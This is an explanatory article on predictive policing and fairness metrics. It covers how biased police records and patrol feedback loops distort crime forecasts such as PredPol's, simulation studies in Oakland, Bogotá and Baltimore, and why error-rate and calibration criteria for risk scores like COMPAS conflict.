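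They infer that officers shift from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones when crime rises. This is plausible, but they had no data on where officers were, and summer crimes in rich areas may be easier to solve. They also measured wealth, not race. If they are right, poor neighbourhoods get less help with burglaries and assaults than richer ones, but could still have more stops for drugs and other minor offences.

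### How much misrecording it takes

Brantingham accepts that officers can be racially biased but argues that their bias often lowers crime forecasts, where critics fear it raises them. Most records begin with a victim. An officer who cares less about Black victims might log a burglary as vandalism or discourage the victim from filing a report, which lowers the forecast for that block. Bias raises a forecast when an officer inflates a suspect's trespass into a burglary. Because police meet victims more often than they catch offenders, Brantingham expects under-policing to be more common.

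He also tested how much misrecording a model can absorb. In the earthquake-style model, the risk of crime at a given place and time *t* is:

Risk = μ + the sum, over past crimes, of θω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background crime rate, tᵢ is the time of each recorded crime, θ is the average number of further crimes each one sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The recorded times are the model's only data, so any bias must enter through them.

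Brantingham simulated 620 crimes at one location and removed between 2 and 20 percent of them at random, to represent officers downgrading crimes. The estimated background rate fell steadily, but almost every estimate stayed within the range that chance alone produced until about 20 percent of the crimes were gone. Adding crimes mattered at a lower threshold, above 5 percent. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) puts that threshold at 10 percent, the next level Brantingham tried.

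Brantingham's result is a good reason not to assume that a few prejudiced reports will wreck a forecast, but it is much less reassuring about a whole city. Chance errors push a block's score up one week and down the next, while a bias pushes it the same way every week, so a bias too small to detect in one block's data can still shift many patrols over a year. He points out that a small bias can move a block from rank 21 to rank 20, which puts it on a list of 20 patrol sites. He removed crimes at random, and says the results might differ if officers tended to downgrade crimes that came in clusters.

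Gaps in reporting can also be far larger than the ones he tested. If victims in Usaquén had reported crimes at the same rate as victims in Kennedy, police would have recorded more than twice as many crimes in Usaquén.

### Why deleting race does not help

PredPol said that its forecasts used only the type, place and time of each crime. Leaving race out of the data does not prevent a racial disparity in patrols. Suppose Eastgate's residents are 90 percent Black and Westgate's are 90 percent White. The two areas have the same amount of crime, but Eastgate has three times as many records, so the model gives it 75 of every 100 patrol hours. The average Black resident then lives in an area with 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 = 70 patrol hours, and the average White resident in one with 30.

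A place-based forecast cannot leave out location, because its purpose is to choose locations. A person-based score could leave out home addresses, but a count of past police contacts, like the one in Los Angeles's Operation LASER, would still partly reflect where someone lives.

Location also carries real information about crime. Richardson told the National Academies workshop that redlining, the practice of denying loans to Black neighbourhoods, had helped concentrate social problems in poorer non-White areas. More police then went to those areas and made more stops and arrests. An address there can therefore predict both more crime and a higher chance that police will record it. A model that has only police records cannot separate the two, and a developer who removed every variable associated with race would also lose some information about the real risk of crime.

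The error does not always fall on Black neighbourhoods. In simulations of Baltimore based on the city's 2018 and 2019 crime records, Semsar and colleagues found that a PredPol-style model and a simpler hot-spot method both came to favour White neighbourhoods when assigning officers. However, the study treated the records as complete and assumed that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate, so it could not detect the kind of error that Akpinar and her co-authors found in Bogotá.

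## How patrols change the data that direct them

Police records misstate crime even before any software uses them. Officers who patrol where a forecast sends them then add new records, which can worsen the existing error or slowly remove it, depending on how the model works and on what officers and residents each add to the data.

### The aftershock model

Statisticians call PredPol's aftershock model self-exciting. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives its formula, which is the one Brantingham tested at one location, but with a separate background rate μ for each area of the map. The software fits μ, the number of aftershocks θ and the fading speed ω by expectation-maximization. It estimates which crimes were aftershocks of which others, calculates the values that best fit that estimate, and repeats both steps until the values stop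 changing.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every 50 days, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1. The day after a burglary, the aftershock term is 0.3 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.027. The forecast more than doubles, to 0.047, which could easily put the box on the patrol list. After 30 days the aftershock term has shrunk to 0.0015.

A record also has a slower effect. If police keep recording crimes in a box, the software's estimate of its background rate rises and stays higher for as long as those records remain in the training data. Both effects depend on records, so a burglary that nobody reports does not change the forecast.

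A police department has patrol cars in only a few places at once, and a crime forecast changes where they go and therefore which crimes they detect. Earthquake forecasters do not have this problem because their forecasts do not move the seismographs. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), citing an article by Caroline Haskins, points out that seismographs are everywhere, so they pick up an earthquake wherever it happens.

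### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the aftershock model on drug crime in Oakland. They chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. They estimated the number of drug users in each grid square by applying the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was much the same across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-White, low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

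Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records to make a forecast for every day of 2011, and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have come under targeted patrols at about twice the rate of White residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the White rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across races, so if the estimates correctly show where drug crime happens, most of this gap is unwarranted.

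That condition is disputable, because the survey estimates put drug use where people live, and people also use and sell drugs elsewhere. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65 percent of the police incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. This is a fair answer for possession, but home addresses are a poor guide to the other third of the incidents. She also says that the police data included drug incidents that did not end in an arrest, so the result does not come from using arrests alone.

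Lum and Isaac found the twofold gap in a simulation without a feedback loop. They assumed that extra patrols would not change what the police recorded, so the forecasts reproduced the pattern in the existing data. In a second simulation, they added 20 percent to the crimes observed in every square that the algorithm targeted and included the additions in later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares increasingly exceeded the rate elsewhere. This result does not depend on the drug-use estimates, since it would occur even if the original records were accurate.

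The 20 percent figure is an assumption, and it keeps the feedback loop fairly small. A square with 100 recorded drug incidents a year would have 120 if officers patrolled it every day. A feedback loop can have a much larger effect when the only data are incidents that officers discover themselves.

### One officer and two areas

Ensign and colleagues proved this with an urn model, a standard device from probability theory. In their model, a precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each crime on record, with a different colour for each area. Every morning a dispatcher draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to that ball's area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the dispatcher adds another ball of the same colour. The officer is unbiased and discovers crime at its true rate, so the officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A on a visit to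 A and λ_B on a visit to B.

Let *x* be A's share of the balls, which is also the chance that the officer goes to A. On any day, the chance of a new ball for A is xλ_A, and the chance of a new ball for B is (1 − x)λ_B. Therefore:

A's share of new balls = xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

Suppose that visits find crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B, and that the urn starts half and half. A's share of the new balls is 0.05 / 0.105, or 47.6 percent. A's share of the urn therefore falls below half, so the officer visits A less often, which lowers A's share of new balls further. Once A's share of the urn falls to 47.6 percent, A gets only 45.2 percent of the new balls.

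The odds that a new ball belongs to A are always 10/11 of A's current odds in the urn. The mix therefore cannot settle between the extremes, and the only stable end point is an urn in which practically every ball belongs to B. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by Henrik Renlund to show that the urn ends there with probability 1. By their standard of good policing, an area's share of patrols should match its share of crime, which for A is 10/21, or 47.6 percent. A's share of the urn passes through that figure and keeps falling toward zero.

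The proof shows where the urn ends up but not how soon. With rates this close, the number of A balls grows roughly as the number of B balls to the power 10/11. If the urn starts with 100 of each, B would need about 200,000 balls before it had twice as many as A, and no precinct will record that many crimes under one forecasting system. But departments usually train their models on recent data, which is like discarding old balls. This speeds up the process because each new discovery then makes up a larger share of the evidence.

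Ensign and colleagues tried this urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of being removed each day. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with the area that had the second most, 379, and with a randomly chosen area that had only 7. Estimated drug use differed far less, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the first area in both comparisons.

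PredPol's own model failed differently from the urn model, in which patrols steadily concentrated in a single area. The researchers simulated a year of patrols 300 times, retraining the model each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The split of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares.

### When two areas have the same crime rate

If λ_A equals λ_B, A's share of new balls is exactly *x*, so the mix has no tendency to move in either direction, and chance determines where it ends up. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the first discovery is in A, the officer then goes to A two-thirds of the time until the next discovery. As balls build up, each new one changes the mix less, so the mix settles near wherever it happens to be.

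The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. With one of each, every final split is equally likely. With many balls at the start, the final share is usually close to the starting share. Eastgate and Westgate, the two invented areas, have equal crime but 300 and 100 records, so Eastgate would very probably end up with between 70 and 80 percent of patrols. Patrols directed by the records would never correct the original error, though they would not make it much worse. An officer who ignored the records and chose an area by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the two had the same amount of crime.

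Chance can have the same effect on a larger map. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered synthetic crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and ran an aftershock model for 40 days of simulated policing. Feedback loops appeared even though no cell was riskier than any other. They attribute the loops to the choice of model, because it is built on the theory that crimes cluster.

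Semsar and colleagues, who ran the Baltimore simulations, doubt this explanation. The Chapman simulation sent police to the ten highest-ranked cells, so they would have patrolled only ten cells even if the model had rated every cell the same. When Chapman's team removed the feedback, no hot spots formed. The urn model supports Semsar's view, since it has no aftershock term and early chance differences still become entrenched. An aftershock model may entrench them faster because it gives recent records extra weight.

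### Correcting for where officers went

The urn goes wrong because it counts discoveries without allowing for how often the officer looked. Ensign and colleagues' repair is to draw a second ball after each discovery, and to add the new ball only if the second one has the other colour. A discovery in A therefore counts only with probability 1 − x, the chance that the patrol would have gone to B:

Chance of adding an A ball = x × λ_A × (1 − x)

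Chance of adding a B ball = (1 − x) × λ_B × x

Dividing one expression by the other cancels the x(1 − x) they share and leaves λ_A/λ_B. New balls now arrive in proportion to the true crime rates however the officer's time is split, and the urn's mix approaches that proportion.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to either area, A or B, and spends 90 of every 100 days in A. The records would then contain nine crimes in A and one in B. The repair keeps a tenth of the discoveries in A and nine-tenths of those in B, which leaves 0.9 for each but discards more than 80 percent of the data. Ensign and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps every record but gives it less weight the more often police visit the area. Survey statisticians do the same when some people were more likely than others to enter the sample.

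In the Oakland tests, the repaired urn settled at the correct shares. PredPol's forecasts also moved around those shares, though still with a lot of noise. The researchers did not have to change PredPol itself, because they filtered the incidents before the model used them.

The repair would be harder to apply in a real department. It depends on every area having some chance of a visit, but PredPol tells officers to patrol the boxes with the highest scores. If a box never makes the list and officers never go there, there are no discoveries to reweight. The department also has to know where its officers went. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (The Markup, 2021) examined 38 agencies that had used PredPol, and only one gave reporters more than a few days of data on when officers were inside the forecast boxes.

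### How far victims' reports weaken the loop

PredPol argues that most of this does not apply to its product. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company used crimes that victims had reported, such as burglaries and car thefts. Victims' calls produce records even in areas that police do not patrol.

The urn can include these reports. Suppose that reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, and that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. Each day A gains a number of balls proportional to λ_A for its reports and a further xλ_A for the officer's discoveries. B gains λ_B and (1 − x)λ_B. The mix settles where A's share of the daily gain equals its share of the urn:

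x = (λ_A + xλ_A) / (λ_A + xλ_A + λ_B + (1 − x)λ_B)

For Oakland, the solutions are much closer to the correct shares than the urn without reports.

| Share of patrols going to the area with most records | Against the runner-up | Against a random area |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 57% | 61% |
| Discovered incidents only | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported incidents, equal weight | 60% | 66% |

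The area with more crime still gets too many patrols, because the officer goes there more often and finds more on each visit. Only the discoveries depend on where the officer goes, so the error disappears only if they have no weight or the two areas have the same rate of discovery. Ensign and colleagues note that a department has little use for forecasts when crime rates are equal, so the loop does the most damage where rates differ and forecasting is supposed to help.

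If areas A and B have equal crime and reports are accurate, the same equation implies that patrols gradually become evenly split between them, however biased the starting records. But if A's residents report crimes twice as often as B's, two-thirds of patrols end up in A, exactly as if the model had used reports alone. The officer is equally likely to find crime on a visit to either area but visits A twice as often, so adding discovered incidents to the data does not correct for gaps in reporting like the ones in Bogotá. Ensign and colleagues say that their own correction might also fail if reports do not match true crime.

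They also suspect that they overstated how much the reports help by assuming that patrols do not affect them. A resident who would not phone about a stolen bicycle might mention it to an officer parked outside, and the department would then have a report that it would not have received without the patrol.

MacDonald's account of the data is also incomplete. Departments sent PredPol crime reports through an automatic feed, and police and outside experts told The Markup that these feeds included incidents that officers had reported. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that arrests at a low-income housing complex had gone into the algorithm along with 911 calls. Some of the arrests were for trespassing by people the complex had banned, an offence that patrolling officers can easily discover.

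Four places, including Niles, Illinois, and Piscataway, New Jersey, used the software to predict drug crimes. MacDonald said the company advised its clients against this but left the decision to them. Piscataway's police chief did not recall any such advice. Nearly every agency also combined different kinds of crime in one forecast. Grass Valley, California, combined weapons offences with assaults, commercial burglaries and car accidents, so a gun that an officer found in a search could also raise a box's burglary score.

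PredPol's founders accepted in a 2018 paper that place-based forecasts can concentrate on areas that already have police attention, leading to more arrests and more forecasts there. The reply that the data come from victims' reports is a good reason to expect a weak feedback loop in a department that forecasts only burglary and car theft, but it does not cover the departments that added drug, weapons or trespassing offenses to their forecasts.

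### Three hundred days in Baltimore

The urn model has two areas with fixed crime rates. Semsar and colleagues instead simulated a whole city from Baltimore's recorded crimes. Starting from 1 January 2019, a model assigned officers to neighbourhoods each day for 300 days. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75 percent chance and three had an 87.5 percent chance. The detected crimes then joined the data for the next day's forecast.

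The researchers compared the PredPol model with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever recent records are densest. They tested hot spots policing with one month of records and with one year. They ran each method 20 times in each of eight settings, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the data included reports of 40 percent of crimes or only what officers detected.

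Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was usually more accurate and fairer. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it had the smallest gap in officers relative to crime between Black and White neighbourhoods. These advantages largely held when the researchers varied the reporting rate from zero to 60 percent.

PredPol's allocations also got worse over time in more of the settings.

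| Settings, out of eight, in which inequality grew over 300 days | PredPol | Hot spots, one year of records | Hot spots, one month of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in officers relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

By the last day of the simulation, hot spots policing with a year of records was the most accurate method in six settings. A longer history seems to slow the feedback loop, because each day's detections make up a smaller part of the data. Semsar and colleagues infer that PredPol might become the less fair method in a longer simulation. The evidence for this is stronger for inequality between individual neighbourhoods than for inequality between races, because the reporting rate affected how the methods ranked on the speed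 at which racial bias grew.

The racial gap shrank in some settings, which the urn model would not predict. In all of these, neighbourhoods of one race started with the most patrols, and the policing model was moving officers towards neighbourhoods of the other. The gap narrows as patrols approach equality, but it could widen again in the opposite direction if the shift continues past that point. Real crime also shifts from month to month, so victims' reports can draw patrols to a new area and interrupt a feedback loop building up elsewhere.

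The direction of the drift depended on the crimes in the data. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods, and apart from Downtown, the places that most often had a larger share of officers than of crime were all Black. The drift towards White neighbourhoods appeared in most of the settings that used all crimes, where PredPol over-policed Mount Vernon and Canton. White neighbourhoods have a much larger share of Baltimore's total crime than of its assaults. Even so, Black neighbourhoods had more officers on average in most of the simulations, so the drift towards White neighbourhoods often narrowed the gap without reversing it. Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood, had too many officers under every method.

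A second study of Baltimore also found that the direction of bias can change, but its evidence is much weaker. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) trained a neural network to place 60 patrols following the pattern of past crimes, then compared how often the patrols would detect crimes affecting Black and White residents. The average ratio of the Black rate to the White rate was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019.

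The last figure comes from dividing by White detection rates close to zero, and the average gap in detection rates was only 1.6 percentage points. The paper's other ratios for 2019, about 0.09 and 0.51, point in the opposite direction. When Barman and Barman used residents' reports in place of patrols, the yearly average ratios stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 in Baltimore and came to 1.2 in Chicago. They take this as a sign that reports dampen the feedback loop. The results show at most that the ratios vary less with reports than with patrols, because the simulation has no loop. They retrained the network each month on the city's recorded crimes, not on what the simulated patrols had found.

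### What a runaway loop requires

All of these simulations assume that patrols don't prevent crime. If they do, a patrol can lower an area's score instead of raising it. Suppose residents of a box report ten burglaries a month, and a daily patrol deters two of them while discovering one offence that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The total falls to nine, the score drops, and the patrol moves elsewhere. On a corner where people sell drugs and nobody calls the police, a patrol might scare away half the buyers and still raise the number of records from zero to six. The feedback loop starts only when officers add more records than they prevent, which is much more likely for drugs than for burglary. Ratcliffe et al. tested the deterrent effect in the field by giving some predicted areas a dedicated police car.

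In the urn model, twice as many visits also produce twice as many discoveries. In practice, the second officer on a street will often see what the first has already recorded. Suppose that four times the patrols find only twice the crime. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, B's share of patrols would then settle at about 55 percent. The correct share is 52 percent, and the urn model gives 100 percent. Diminishing returns like these keep the loop from running away, so it only modestly exaggerates the difference between the areas. On the other hand, Semsar and colleagues point out that officers who know they are in a predicted area may be more vigilant, which would strengthen the loop.

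Officers sent to a forecast location do not always look for crime there. Officials in some cities told The Markup that officers often drove to the location and did their paperwork. The Markup also checked arrest records from 11 jurisdictions and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime for that period. This is the best evidence from real departments against a strong feedback loop, but it is hard to interpret because most agencies would not show whether officers had followed the forecasts. Officers may have gone and found nothing extra, or they may never have gone. Arrest records also leave out incidents that officers record without arresting anyone. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a field experiment in Los Angeles that compared arrests after an algorithm chose the patrol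 locations with arrests after analysts chose them. The experiment did not track how the forecasts changed over the long term.

How unfair a predictive policing system becomes may depend most on how much crime police discover outside the areas it sends them to. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) tested an aftershock model under 105 combinations of assumptions, using synthetic crime data like those Akpinar and her co-authors built for Bogotá. In the simulations, police learned of 80 to 100 percent of crimes in the forecast areas and 20 to 50 percent elsewhere. On average, the measure of unequal treatment between districts rose from 0.7 percent to 21.5 percent by the end of the simulation. The discovery rate outside the forecast areas accounted for 69 percent of the variation in how unfair the system became, and the rate inside them for 5 percent. The paper suggests that departments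 keep some officers outside the forecast areas. Those officers would find fewer crimes per shift, but their records could help correct the model when it had ranked a neighbourhood too low.

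## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

In the Baltimore simulations, whether PredPol or hot spots policing was fairer depended on what the researchers measured. Audits of real patrol forecasts and family risk scores face the same difficulty. In *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023) list seven definitions of fairness that a child-protection agency could use, and they found no agreement on when to use each one. Some of the definitions conflict, so a tool that meets one will usually fail another.

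### Four metrics from one table

Most fairness metrics come from a small table that counts people by whether a model flagged them and whether the predicted outcome occurred. For example, a county might run a risk model on 1,000 Black families and flag those with high scores, then investigate all 1,000 and learn which of them lose a child to foster care.

| 1,000 Black families | Flagged | Not flagged |
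|---|---|---|
| Lose a child to foster care | 120 | 80 |
| Keep their children | 120 | 680 |

The county does the same with 1,000 White families. The model flags 60 of the 100 that lose a child and 60 of the 900 that do not.

| Metric | Calculation for Black families | Black families | White families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all families flagged | 240 / 1,000 | 24% | 12% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among families that keep their children | 120 / 800 | 15% | 6.7% |
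| False negative rate: share not flagged among families that lose a child | 80 / 200 | 40% | 40% |
| Predictive value: share of flagged families that lose a child | 120 / 240 | 50% | 50% |

The false positive rate is the chance that a parent is flagged when their child would never have gone into care. In this county, it is more than twice as high for Black parents. The false negative rate matters most to a child in danger, because it is the chance that the model gives no warning. Investigators see only the predictive value. Half of the flagged families they visit will have a child placed in care, whatever the family's race, so nothing in their daily work would suggest that the model wrongly flags Black parents at a higher rate.

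A patrol forecast flags a box on the map for one day. For a resident, the selection rate is how often officers are sent to his block. A false positive is a day when they come but no burglary would have happened, and a false negative is a burglary on a block that wasn't flagged. Because burglary is rare, most flags are false positives. A box with a forecast of 0.047 burglaries a day may well be flagged. Even if that forecast is exactly right, the box will have no burglary on about 95 days in 100, and officers may still stop people there on those days.

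Auditors often compare selection rates as a ratio. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a group's hiring rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The rule is awkward to apply to risk scores because being flagged is a burden, unlike being hired. In the invented county, the White selection rate is half the Black rate, which is far below the 80 percent threshold. But 76 percent of Black families and 88 percent of White families are not flagged, and the ratio of those figures is 0.86, which passes.

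Equal selection rates would also be a poor goal if children in one group were in more danger. Some audits therefore compare a group's share of flags with its share of known harm. In one New Zealand model, Māori children made up 69 percent of those with scores in the top 5 percent, but 61 percent of those known to have been maltreated by age two. Relative to known maltreatment, Māori children had about 1.4 times as many top scores as other children. The researchers who found this, cited by Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, concluded that the model flagged too many Māori children. The comparison cannot show why, because the number of flags per harmed child equals (1 − false negative rate) / predictive value, so a high figure can mean more false alarms, fewer missed children, or both.

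### Calibration

Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone chooses a cut-off. A tool that scores families from 1 to 20 is calibrated by race if, at every score, Black and White families have a child removed from home equally often. Screeners can then interpret an 18 the same way for both groups. Without calibration, a screener who noticed the difference in removal rates would have a reason to treat equal scores differently by race.

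A calibrated tool can still have unequal predictive values. Suppose that, among both Black and White families, 30 percent of those who score 18 and 50 percent of those who score 20 have a child removed. The tool is calibrated at those scores. But if 90 percent of flagged White families score 18 and the rest score 20, and the proportions are reversed for flagged Black families, the predictive value is 32 percent for White families and 48 percent for Black families. An auditor who looked only at predictive values might infer that the county required stronger evidence before it flagged a Black family, although the cut-off was the same for everyone.

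### Why the error rates cannot all match

In the invented county, the predictive values and false negative rates are equal but the false positive rates are not. This follows from the base rates, which are 10 percent for White families and 20 percent for Black families. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. As a share of all families:

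Correct flags = p × (1 − FNR)

For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a predictive value of 50 percent, for example, there is one false flag for each correct one. Therefore:

False flags = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by 1 − p, the share of families without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A risk score's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR): FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). Suppose the score has a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.4 for two groups. If the first group's base rate is 10 percent, its FPR is 1/9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7 percent. If the second group's base rate is 20 percent, its FPR is 1/4 × 1 × 0.6, or 15 percent. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to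 show that if base rates differ and predictive values are equal, at least one of the two error rates must differ too.

If the county lowered the Black false positive rate to 6.7 percent and kept the predictive value at 50 percent, the model would have to miss 73 percent of the Black children who end up in care, up from 40 percent. If it kept the miss rate at 40 percent instead, the predictive value for Black families would have to rise to 69 percent, which would take a more accurate model, not just a different cut-off. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases the best compromise is to let predictive values differ, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each group. In her data, even small differences in predictive value allowed a wide range of error rates, so there is more room for compromise than the algebra might suggest.

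She also translated a gap in false positive rates into days under investigation. If the county began investigating only flagged families, for 60 days each, Black families that would keep their children anyway would spend an average of 9 days under investigation, compared with 4 days for White families in the same position.

The debate over these metrics began with COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that the tool falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score had the same predictive value for both races. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's version of the data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent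 for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. At those base rates, equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The real ratio was higher because the tool also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among White defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, which does not depend on a cut-off. It has three conditions:

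- The scores are calibrated probabilities in each group, so that 30 percent of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate. To see why, let *a* be the average score of people with the outcome and *b* the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

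p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

This rearranges to b = p × (1 − a + b). If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if b = 0 and a = 1. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but it would then be useless for ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so a sergeant or hotline screener who ranked people by hand would face the same conflict.

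### When officials record one group more often

The identity and the theorem apply to whatever outcome is in the data. If officials record that outcome more often in one group, a tool can pass all these tests and still target people unfairly.

A hypothetical police force uses a model to score 1,000 young men in a heavily patrolled, mostly Black neighbourhood and 1,000 in a lightly patrolled, mostly White one. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter of those in the second, whether or not the model has flagged them.

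| | Heavy patrols | Light patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Men who offend | 200 | 400 |
| Men whom police arrest | 100 | 100 |
| Men flagged | 220 | 220 |
| Flagged men whom police arrest | 40 | 40 |
| False positive rate, judged by arrests | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate, judged by arrests | 60% | 60% |
| Predictive value, judged by arrests | 18% | 18% |
| False positive rate, judged by offending | 17.5% | 10% |

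Every metric based on arrests is equal across the two neighbourhoods, and the flag is also calibrated. But police arrest 40 of the 80 flagged offenders in the Black neighbourhood, where patrols are heavy, and 40 of the 160 in the White neighbourhood, where patrols are light. The other flagged men are innocent, 140 of them in the Black neighbourhood and 60 in the White one. An innocent man is 75 percent more likely to be flagged if he lives under heavy patrols, an unwarranted disparity that no audit of the arrest data would find.

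Unequal recording can also create a conflict between metrics that need not exist. If Black and White families in the invented county were equally dangerous but officials removed Black children more readily, the base rates of 10 and 20 percent would reflect the officials' decisions. The county could then cite the impossibility theorem to excuse a gap that better data would shrink.

Chouldechova warned that this problem could undermine her own results. Police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, according to the FBI, so some people in her data with no new offence on record had probably committed one. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) cites research by Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell, which found that even small biases in the labels are enough to produce racial gaps in how well such tools perform.

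In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how racial differences in the chance that an offence leads to arrest affect four risk tools in current use. They calculated scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age and arrest history. The Black people's scores were higher by only 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range. They then used national surveys of drug use and crime victims to estimate how often an offence leads to an arrest in each group. They divided arrests by that rate to estimate total offences, and distributed the offences that had not led to arrest among the people in the sample. When they compared people with similar estimated offending, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 percent.

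The gap grew because Black people in the data were more likely to be arrested for a given offence, so they had longer records and higher scores than White people who had offended as much. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers applied national arrest rates to one Texas county, and the results depend on how they assigned the missing offences. The figures still show how much an audit's result can change depending on whether it measures arrests or offending.

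Accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because fewer offences lead to the same record there, but police are more likely to arrest them again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, adding it also worsens the model's predictions of crime, and a developer who tested both versions against arrest data would choose the one that predicts crime less accurately.

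Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply this point to COMPAS. Opponents of fairness constraints say that they make predictions less accurate and so lead courts to release more people who will commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that errors measured against biased rearrest data cannot show this, and that a constrained model might even predict violent crime better. Their first claim is convincing, but the second is harder to establish because, as they acknowledge, nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes.

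### Judging searches by what they find

Data on police searches partly avoid the bias in arrest records, because an officer who searches a car usually learns whether it contains drugs or weapons. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of White drivers, officers are probably searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The test compares predictive values across groups, using officers' decisions instead of a model's predictions.

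*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* applies the outcome test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments. Officers searched 5.4 percent of the Black drivers they stopped, 4.1 percent of the Hispanic drivers and 3.1 percent of the White drivers. They found contraband in 29 percent of searches of Black drivers, 19 percent of searches of Hispanic drivers and 32 percent of searches of White drivers. By these figures, officers had a lower standard for searching Black and Hispanic drivers than for searching White drivers.

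These averages can mislead. Suppose every White driver has either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, every Black driver has either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance, and officers can tell which. If they search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, their searches succeed 75 percent of the time with White drivers and 50 percent with Black drivers. The outcome test then indicates bias against Black drivers, even though officers apply the same rule to everyone. Bias would show in the success rate for the least suspicious people officers still search, but the test averages over everyone they search, including people far above the cut-off. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

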